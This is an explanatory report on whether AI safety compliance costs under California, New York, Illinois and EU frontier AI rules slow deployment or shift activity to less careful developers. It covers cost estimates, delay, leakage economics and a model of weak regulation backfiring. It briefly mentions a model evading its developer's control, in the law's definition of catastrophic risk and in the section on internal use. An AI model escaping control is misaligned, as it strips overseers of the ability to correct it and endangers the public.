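# Do AI safety compliance costs slow deployment or push it toward less careful actors?

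## What are AI safety compliance costs, and how could they change who deploys AI?

AI safety compliance costs are the money, staff time and delay that a safety rule adds to the safety work an AI developer would have done anyway. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules since 2025, and the European Union began to enforce its own in August 2026. The rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines that group in its own way.

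Safety compliance can delay the release of a model in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, recommends that evaluators get at least twenty working days with a model before release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). As supporters of the rule expect, testing during those four weeks could reveal dangerous faults before the public has the model. As opponents expect, the same delay could also send customers to a competitor that skipped the tests, some of them permanently.

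Governments have taken both positions. California's legislature justified its law by citing the risk that models built without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" could cause a catastrophe. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, the Trump administration has opposed state laws on frontier AI out of concern that overregulation would discourage development while the United States competes with China. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, he wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

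People often conflate three effects of AI safety rules. A rule can slow deployment, move activity to less careful actors, or give incumbents (firms already established in the market) an advantage over smaller rivals. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

### What the rules in force require

The three state laws share one template, which California set in 2025. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (FLOP), counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute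 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model, but they don't need permission to release it.

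In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach of collecting evidence first, because legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. This lighter approach also reflects what could become law. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to industry practice passed, and both the California and New York bills lost their requirements for mandatory outside evaluation during the legislative process.

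New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and makes large developers file a statement of ownership and share the regulator's running costs. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) goes further and requires a yearly independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

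The EU's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models too. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code of Practice as their way of complying. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, wherever they are headquartered.

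| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP for safety duties |
| Revenue line for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
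| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the Code |
| Outside scrutiny | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | Same as California | Yearly independent audit | External evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

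The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a 3 percent fine comes to €600 million, while a violation in California costs it at most $1 million. New York's original act allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the 2026 amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but in all three states the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

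No federal statute covers the same ground, but Congress has three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, compares them: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would probably cost developers most, since they would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That would delay sales for as long as the agency took to decide, whereas a disclosure law lets developers choose the release date and publish their report that day. Passage does not look close. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven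 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January must start again. Meanwhile, the White House has acted without a statute, through its task force on superintelligent AI, SI Force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The kinds of cost

Compliance costs include only the spending that a rule adds, and the leading AI companies already spend a fairly large amount on safety. California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks. Under the state's SB 53, developers can also use a system card, the technical document that many of them issue with a model anyway, in place of a separate report. The law therefore costs a company rather little if it has a working safety team and a good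 deal if it doesn't, so the less careful companies pay more among those the law covers. Opponents are worried about the companies it doesn't cover.

Some of the cost is fixed and does not grow with a firm's size or sales. California requires every large developer to have a framework and an anonymous reporting channel for its staff, and Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028, whether the developer's revenue is $600 million or a hundred times that. The larger company's audit may well cost more, but it is unlikely to cost a hundred times more, so fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Other costs are variable and rise with activity, so a company that releases six models a year writes six reports and runs its tests six times.

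Delay cost is what a firm loses when a rule makes it release a product later. It can exceed all other compliance costs, because an AI model may lead the market for only a few months. The state laws directly cause very little delay, since developers may publish the report on the day of release. The EU Code's recommended evaluation period can cause more, unless the developer would have tested for that long anyway.

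The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature rewrote it within months. There has even been confusion about who is covered. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* stated that no existing model passed the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three in May 2026. A model can also pass the threshold after its first training run, because fine-tuning adds to the total. A firm that is unsure of its obligations pays lawyers or waits. Brookings also reports that some venture investors worry customers and backers will come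 to expect the same paperwork from start-ups that fall well outside the law's scope.

These costs rise more slowly than the number of laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the template shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. A developer can use one framework for all three laws, and if it can report an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline, it can also meet California's 15-day deadline. The audit is the main new expense that Illinois adds.

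### How a developer can respond

A developer's simplest response to compliance costs is to pay them out of profit or raise prices slightly, which doesn't change who deploys AI or when. It can instead delay the release everywhere, or withhold the product only from the market that has the rule. Customers in that market must then wait or find another supplier.

Relocating is a limited way to avoid compliance costs. The EU's duties are market-access rules, which apply to everyone who sells in the EU, wherever the product was made. New York's law likewise covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it still applies to a company that moves its offices to Texas but keeps its customers in Manhattan. A firm can also arrange its business so that lighter rules apply, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. Brookings mentions critics who expect companies to train just below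 the compute threshold or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold.

The remaining outcome, which no developer chooses, is that users leave because a regulated developer's product arrives later, costs more or refuses more requests. When they move to firms or places the rule doesn't cover, the shift is called leakage. The leakage rate is the growth in activity that the rule causes among unregulated firms, divided by the reduction it causes among regulated ones. If a rule leads regulated developers to handle 100 million fewer requests a day, and unregulated developers gain 30 million as a result, the rate is 30 percent. Measuring the effect on harm also requires knowing what those requests were for and how the new suppliers handle them.

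The state laws make leakage possible, as California's legislature knew. In SB 53's findings, it stated its aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Development, internal use and release

A rule that slows a model's public release need not slow its training or its use inside the company. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that holds a model back for six months can still use it during that time to write code or help build its successor. For example, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the model could reportedly already find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to CSIS.

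The laws differ in how they treat this period. California requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks, normally every three months. New York forbids large developers from even developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under that definition, a company could arguably postpone much of its EU burden by keeping a model in-house.

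How much a delayed public release reduces risk depends on the harm. It does postpone misuse of the model by criminals. But when the concern is that a model will escape its developer's control, months of heavy internal use may be as risky as a launch, and counting delayed releases would overstate what the rule achieved.

### Who counts as a less careful actor

A less careful actor is a developer or user who takes weaker measures against a given harm. Care has to be judged by conduct, separately for each harm, because a company may screen thoroughly for help with biological weapons and do little about fraud. Developers that are small, foreign or open-weight (publishing their trained models for anyone to download and run) may be less careful, but this needs to be shown in each case, though it is often assumed.

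Anthropic is a counterexample. It is younger and smaller than Google, and foreign to a European regulator. Yet it received a B– in a tracker, cited by CSIS, that grades companies on the safety commitments they made at Seoul in 2024, while the other leading laboratories received a C or worse. Such grades rely on what companies disclose, so they are a rough guide to conduct. The 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS also cites, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Because the best-known developers differ this much, a customer who leaves a large company for a smaller one may end up with a more careful supplier.

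## How much does it cost a developer to comply?

Safety rules add paperwork and testing that cost the largest AI developers very little compared with what they spend on models. Published estimates range from tens of thousands of dollars a year for a reporting duty to about €1.4 million for evaluating and documenting one very large model. By comparison, Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The estimates mostly leave out the cost of delay, which can be far higher than the cost of paperwork. They are also rough, and several come from people who were arguing for or against a rule.

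### Estimates for a single model

The most detailed estimate dates from December 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under discussion. Article 28b would have required developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with help from independent experts, write extensive technical documentation and run a quality management system.

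The Future Society assumed that a developer training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would need five extra full-time staff for three months, which comes to €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. External evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management a flat €360,000. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which the American state laws now begin to apply, the staff would need more than five months and the total would reach about €1.4 million. The Future Society estimated that compliance would equal 1.34 percent of the €61 million investment needed to build the smaller model and 0.07 percent of the almost €2 billion needed for the larger one.

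The Future Society called its calculations back-of-the-envelope and used them to recommend stricter rules. Some of its assumptions raise the estimated cost, such as the high salaries and a second external evaluation after the developer fails the first. But it also counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment in one model, although a developer can reuse them for the next. If it had counted only that model's portion of the price, compliance would be a several times larger share of the investment. The total also counts the months of evaluation only as salaries. If evaluation delayed a launch, the developer could lose much more than €1.4 million.

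*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper on automating compliance, cites a far higher estimate. Laurer and colleagues estimated in 2021 that compliance with the AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. That estimate predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the project. The Future Society's figure of €360,000 for documentation and quality management is 0.02 percent of the cost of a €2 billion model but 18 percent of the cost of a €2 million system.

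Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimated the cost of a rule they propose. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" model, trained on the same data and taught to imitate the large one, so that outside researchers could study it. Using Amazon's cloud prices, they calculated that an analog with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for the initial training. They estimated that this was about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model, and doubled the figure to 0.2 percent to allow for staff.

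All four authors work at the AI company Martian. They took their training cost from a 2023 magazine article, so the share would be smaller if measured against a current training budget. The dollar figure may be too low because it omits the security evaluation that their proposal requires before each analog is released. It may also be based on too small a model. An analog must have at least 0.5 percent of the original's parameters, so eight billion parameters are enough only if the frontier model has no more than 1.6 trillion.

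### Estimates in staff hours

Governments usually estimate paperwork in hours. Under an executive order from President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) puts that at 333 hours each if all 15 report. Even if lawyers did all the work, at the $100.61 an hour California's economists assume, each company would pay about $33,500 a year. Several trade groups objected that the bureau had greatly underestimated the work, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

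The proposal is a useful comparison for California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. New York will require these summaries too, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A careful developer would assess the risks anyway, and sending the summary should take less work than the assessment.

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, suspected that official estimates are too low. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the federal proposal and with California's rules on privacy risk assessments.

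| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| Proposed federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that agencies may be systematically underestimating the burden, but his experiment only weakly supports this. ChatGPT's range for the privacy rule includes the official figure, and two of the three models came within about 16 percent of the official figure for the federal proposal. The models had no records of what companies spent, and their answers to the same question differed by a factor of four. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. He has better evidence that official estimates are unreliable, though they err in both directions. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability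 Office, which audits federal agencies, found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Such errors matter more when a rule covers many firms. California's privacy rules apply to up to 52,326 ordinary businesses that handle personal data. At the official estimate of 120 hours per business, the risk assessments would cost each business $6,768 in the first year, or $354 million in total. If that estimate were four times too low, the total would rise by more than $1 billion. By contrast, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice should cover only 5 to 15 providers at any time, according to a policy brief by the think tank interface. If fifteen providers each released three models a year and paid €1.4 million per model, together they would pay about €63 million a year.

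### Comparison with 2026 budgets

Developers' budgets have grown enormously since The Future Society's estimate. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, sources told The Information (*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to its stock-market filing, as reported by Nolan (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends more than €1.4 million every 15 minutes.

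The share depends heavily on the budget used for comparison. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing partly on a consultancy's figures, puts individual training programmes for 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For a $500 million programme, €1.4 million is about 0.3 percent, which is several times The Future Society's own percentage for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A fixed compliance cost becomes a smaller share as these budgets grow.

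The final training run accounts for a minority of what a developer spends on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated its share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 and 22.6 percent for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A duty that costs 0.2 percent as much as the final run would therefore cost about 0.02 to 0.05 percent of these companies' research computing budgets.

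Smaller developers have less room in their budgets for compliance. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that MiniMax had expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. The Future Society's method puts the compliance cost at just under €1 million for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's safety duties now begin. That would be 0.3 to 0.4 percent of MiniMax's expenses over those nine months. A company of that size would notice the cost, especially if it released several such models a year, but could probably pay it.

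None of these estimates includes the cost of changing the product, which can be much larger. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A required safeguard that raised this bill by 1 percent would cost the company about $89 million more in six months. The state laws mostly let developers choose their safeguards, so the laws' direct costs are closer to the cost of the paperwork.

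### Why only the cost beyond existing practice counts

A developer spends almost nothing to comply with a rule that requires what it already does. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, for instance. Supporters of New York's law likewise argued that it codified promises the leading companies had made, according to Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*.

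Suppose a developer spends $3 million testing a model and writing its system card, and would have spent $2.9 million of that without any law. The law then costs it $100,000, and an estimate that attributed the whole $3 million to the law would be 30 times the true cost. The Future Society tried to avoid this mistake by counting only the evaluators a developer would add to its existing testing team. Its figures are therefore too low for a company without one.

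A law that appears to cost almost nothing today because companies already do what it requires could become expensive once it stops them from taking less care. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying in December 2025 that California's law ensures that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". If a company would have cut its testing in 2028 to keep up with a competitor, then from 2028 the law costs it whatever it would have saved.

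### When delay costs more than paperwork

In an illustrative example, three developers have annual budgets of $50 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, and a rule costs each of them $2 million a year in staff, audits and documents. Each developer earns as much as it spends. Its next model will raise revenue by 20 percent, and half of the extra revenue will remain after it pays for the computers that run the model. A month's delay then costs each developer about 0.8 percent of its annual revenue, so the cost of delay grows with the developer's size while the cost of staff, audits and documents stays at $2 million.

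| Annual budget | Paperwork | Paperwork as share of budget | One month's delay | Delay as share of budget | Delay that costs as much as the paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | 4% | $0.4 million | 0.8% | About 5 months |
| $1 billion | $2 million | 0.2% | $8.3 million | 0.8% | About 7 days |
| $10 billion | $2 million | 0.02% | $83 million | 0.8% | About 18 hours |

Relative to its size, the smallest developer spends 200 times as much on paperwork as the largest, while both lose the same share to the delay. Delay costs more than paperwork once it lasts longer than F ÷ (g × k × R) years, where F is the fixed cost of the paperwork, R is annual revenue, g is the proportion by which the new model would raise revenue, and k is the part of that increase left after running costs. With the numbers above, a one-month delay costs more than the paperwork for any developer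 with a budget over $240 million.

The table may understate the cost of delay for a small developer. A start-up with a $50 million budget spends about $4 million a month, and if its first product is stuck in testing, it has no older one to sell and may run out of money. A large company can also suffer lasting damage if customers sign contracts with a competitor while they wait. The $10 billion developer would lose another $100 million if its revenue fell by 2 percent for a year, on the same assumption about running costs.

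A developer can also reduce the cost of a delay by continuing to sell its previous model and using the extra time to improve the new one. It will lose fewer customers if its competitors have to wait as well. A delay that affects only Europe puts only European sales at risk.

The example is probably fairly modest, judging by actual revenues. Anthropic took in $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month, up from $11,555 million in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If delaying a new model by a month cost the company only 1 percent of that month's revenue, it would lose $57 million, more than thirty times The Future Society's estimate for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also keep paying for its computers, though it could use some of them for research. Those it rents at short notice cost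 $5 billion that quarter.

A law that requires approval before release, like the proposed MONITOR Act, could cost a large developer far more than one that requires only disclosure, even if the disclosure forms are long. A small developer would gain more from an exemption or a simpler form.

### Could AI do the compliance work?

AI itself may reduce some of these costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that future AI agents will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. Its two authors generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would make that choice easier.

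They expect AI to take over much of the technical work, such as running safety evaluations, searching another model for weaknesses and monitoring for security incidents. It could also track changes in the law, update company procedures to match, file reports and answer a regulator's questions. AI agents could not guard a data centre, since they work only on computers. Some tests also need people, because they measure what a human attacker could do with the model.

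AI also cannot shorten a waiting period set by law. The paper's example is a rule that forbids developers to distribute the weights of their most advanced models for six months. Automation would therefore reduce the paperwork that burdens small developers more than the delay that costs large ones the most. It could still speed up a launch when testing is holding it up.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that people could not check future AI systems by hand quickly enough, even if cost were no concern. On that view, developers will have to automate compliance whether or not it saves them money.

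The Institute for Law & AI paper also proposes "automatability triggers", which would let a legislature pass a rule now but bring it into force only when software can do most of the work of complying. The authors illustrate this with a bill against exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this currently takes human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met four conditions:

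- It can tell whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly includes no more than 1 percent of models, and wrongly clears no more than 1 percent.
- Every affected company can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

These numbers are placeholders. Compute and revenue thresholds protect small companies from compliance costs by exempting them, which leaves their models outside the rule. A trigger would limit the cost for every company, so the rule could cover small developers too. It would also give software companies a reason to build the test, because they would know that a market was coming.

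The main danger is that the rule could take effect too late. AI might learn to help someone make a pathogen before it learns to test reliably for that ability, and until then the law would have no force. The paper acknowledges this and says the choice depends on whether a legislature worries more about regulating too early or too late. It also acknowledges that the software's savings would be hard to measure.

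The accuracy condition may be even harder to meet. To show that a test wrongly clears at most 1 percent of dangerous models, the government would need many models it already knew were dangerous, and identifying them takes the slow expert trials the test is supposed to replace. A legislature could reduce the risk of waiting indefinitely by setting a date on which the rule takes effect even if nobody has built the software.

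## When does a safety rule cut harm, and when does it move harm elsewhere?

A safety rule can reduce harm at the firms it covers but still increase total harm if enough of their customers move to less careful suppliers. Even if no customers move, the rule can fail if a company it doesn't cover responds by spending less on safety.

### The break-even leakage rate

Suppose regulated firms handle R units of activity, such as millions of requests a day, and each unit causes harm h on average. A rule lowers the harm per unit to h′ but also reduces these firms' activity by d units. A share L of the lost activity moves to unregulated firms, where each unit causes harm u, and the rest stops.

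Before the rule, regulated firms cause harm of R × h. Afterwards they cause (R − d) × h′, and the activity that moved adds L × d × u. Total harm therefore falls if

L < [R × (h − h′) + d × h′] ÷ (d × u)

The break-even leakage rate is the harm the rule prevents at regulated firms divided by the harm it would add if all the lost activity moved elsewhere. If the share that actually moves is higher than this rate, the rule increases total harm.

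For example, suppose a rule reduces regulated firms' activity from 80 units to 70. Before the rule, each unit causes 1 unit of harm at regulated firms and 3 at unregulated firms. If the rule also cuts regulated firms' harm per unit of activity by 20 percent, their total harm falls from 80 to 56 (70 × 0.8), a reduction of 24. If all 10 lost units of activity moved to unregulated firms, they would add 30 units of harm there, so the break-even leakage rate is 24 ÷ 30, or 80 percent. If the rule cuts harm per unit by only 5 percent, regulated firms' total harm falls by 13.5 and the break-even rate is 45 percent.

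| Leakage rate | Change in total harm if the rule makes activity 20% safer | Change in total harm if the rule makes activity 5% safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −24 | −13.5 |
| 30% | −15 | −4.5 |
| 45% | −10.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −9 | +1.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +10.5 |
| 100% | +6 | +16.5 |

A leakage rate of 50 percent therefore can't show by itself whether a rule worked, since the 20 percent improvement outweighs that leakage but the 5 percent improvement doesn't. The worst rule is one that drives away many customers while barely improving safety.

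A weak rule may drive away very few customers, though. If regulated firms lost one unit of activity instead of ten for the same 5 percent improvement, the break-even rate would be 165 percent, so total harm would fall even if every lost customer went to a less careful firm. The American disclosure laws are probably closer to this case, since their paperwork costs large developers little and they cause hardly any delay.

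Leakage also can't raise total harm if unregulated firms gain no more activity than regulated firms lose and cause no more harm per unit of activity than regulated firms did before the rule.

### What determines how much activity moves

Environmental economists worked out the same problem for pollution. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, splits leakage into three factors: how dirty unregulated firms are compared with regulated ones, how much production moves to the unregulated firms, and how much the regulated firms clean up. Ritz measures leakage in emissions, so total emissions rise when leakage exceeds 100 percent. Measured this way, the 50 percent leakage of activity in the example becomes 63 percent leakage of harm for the rule with the larger safety gain and 111 percent for the other.

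Ritz also derives the share of production that moves. In the simplest case, all firms sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The share is then N ÷ (N + 1), where N is the number of unregulated firms, so one unregulated competitor replaces half of the lost production and three replace three quarters. Tougher price competition pushes the share towards 100 percent. Differences between products and the costs of switching supplier reduce it.

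AI models are less interchangeable than sheets of steel, Ritz's main example, so these formulas probably overstate leakage for many customers. A company that has built its software around one model is unlikely to switch just because the next version is four weeks late, though someone who uses a free chatbot can switch in a minute.

A stricter rule doesn't always cause more leakage. Ritz gives the example of firms that can switch from coal to gas. When the carbon price is low, they keep burning coal and produce a little less. Once the price is high enough to make gas worthwhile, their emissions drop sharply and the leakage rate falls. Raising the price beyond that only reduces their production further, and the leakage rate climbs again. By analogy, an AI rule might work best when it is just strict enough to make developers adopt a better safeguard.

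The break-even test counts only harm and leaves out what customers lose when useful activity disappears. Including those losses can change whether a policy is judged worthwhile. In *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, a study of the US cement industry, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) found that a policy charging firms the full social cost of their emissions can still leave society worse off when leakage combines with domestic producers' market power.

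### Catastrophes and other harms that do not add up

Adding up harm per request makes sense for fraud or bad medical advice, where twice as many cases do roughly twice as much damage. It works badly for catastrophes, because a single developer with very few customers can cause one.

Suppose ten careful developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a rule halves it. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe falls from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent. But if the rule also sends a careless developer just enough business to train a model with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the combined chance rises to about 2.5 percent. The rule would then make a catastrophe much more likely even if the leakage rate were tiny. Conversely, if nearly all the danger comes from one leading developer and the rule makes that developer safer, moving millions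 of ordinary requests to smaller companies hardly matters.

Harm can also depend on who gets a capability first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of an AI system that helps both attackers and defenders, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities. In the model, harm depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and can rise more than proportionally as the gap widens. The model adds a one-time loss for open-weight releases, because nobody can recall the copies.

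In Commey's model, holding back a release delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker would have a 61 percent chance of having found one, compared with 50 percent for a defender. Opportunistic criminals, who have few alternatives, would mostly have to wait for the release. These substitution rates are assumptions, and changing the numbers can make any of the four release policies that Commey compares come out best. But the model shows why one average leakage rate could be misleading, because a rule might stop most petty criminals and many hospital security teams but few state hackers.

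### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Safety work can also move between two companies that make one product together. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a company that makes a general-purpose model and another that builds an application on it. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The model maker then decides how safe to make the model, and the application builder decides how much safety to add. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company.

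In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies share equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding one unit costs 1 and adding two costs 4. With no rule, each company stops at one unit, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its share of the extra revenue. The final product then has a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3 (its 4 share of the revenue minus its cost of 1).

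Now suppose the regulator requires the application to reach a safety level of 1.8, below its current level of 2. The model maker can now add nothing, knowing that the builder will have to meet the requirement alone, at a cost of 3.24 (1.8 squared). The builder's half of the revenue is 3.6, so it still makes a profit of 0.36 and stays in business. The model maker collects its own 3.6 at no cost, which is more than the profit of 3 it made before. Final safety therefore falls from 2 to 1.8.

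| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Builder must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Builder must reach 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Model maker must reach 2 and builder 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the builder backfires. A lower floor changes nothing, because the model maker earns more by continuing as before. A floor of 3 makes the product safer, but the model maker contributes only enough to keep the builder from giving up, and the builder's profit falls to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the builder backfires.

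They propose regulating both companies. If the model has to reach a safety level of 2 and the application a level of 4, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 3 to 4. The companies could not rely on a voluntary promise to do this, because once the model maker had invested its 2 units, the application builder could add 1 unit instead of 2 and raise its own profit from 4 to 5, leaving the model maker with 2. A rule prevents this, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

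The result depends on a simplified market with one model maker, one builder that can't switch to another model, and customers who pay for every unit of safety. The rule it concerns also differs from the state laws and the EU's duties for general-purpose models, because those fall on the model maker. A law that made hospitals or banks responsible for the AI they use, but put no duties on the companies that supply it, would be closer to the case that backfires.

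In the break-even test, backfiring means that h′ is higher than h. If a rule made regulated activity 5 percent more harmful and the other numbers stayed the same, it would increase total harm once leakage passed 22 percent.

### What buyers already pay for

Companies that use AI already have a reason to pay for some safety, because accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency may lose customers or pay a fine, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, or train the model further itself. The model provider can therefore profit from safety even if nobody blames it for the accident.

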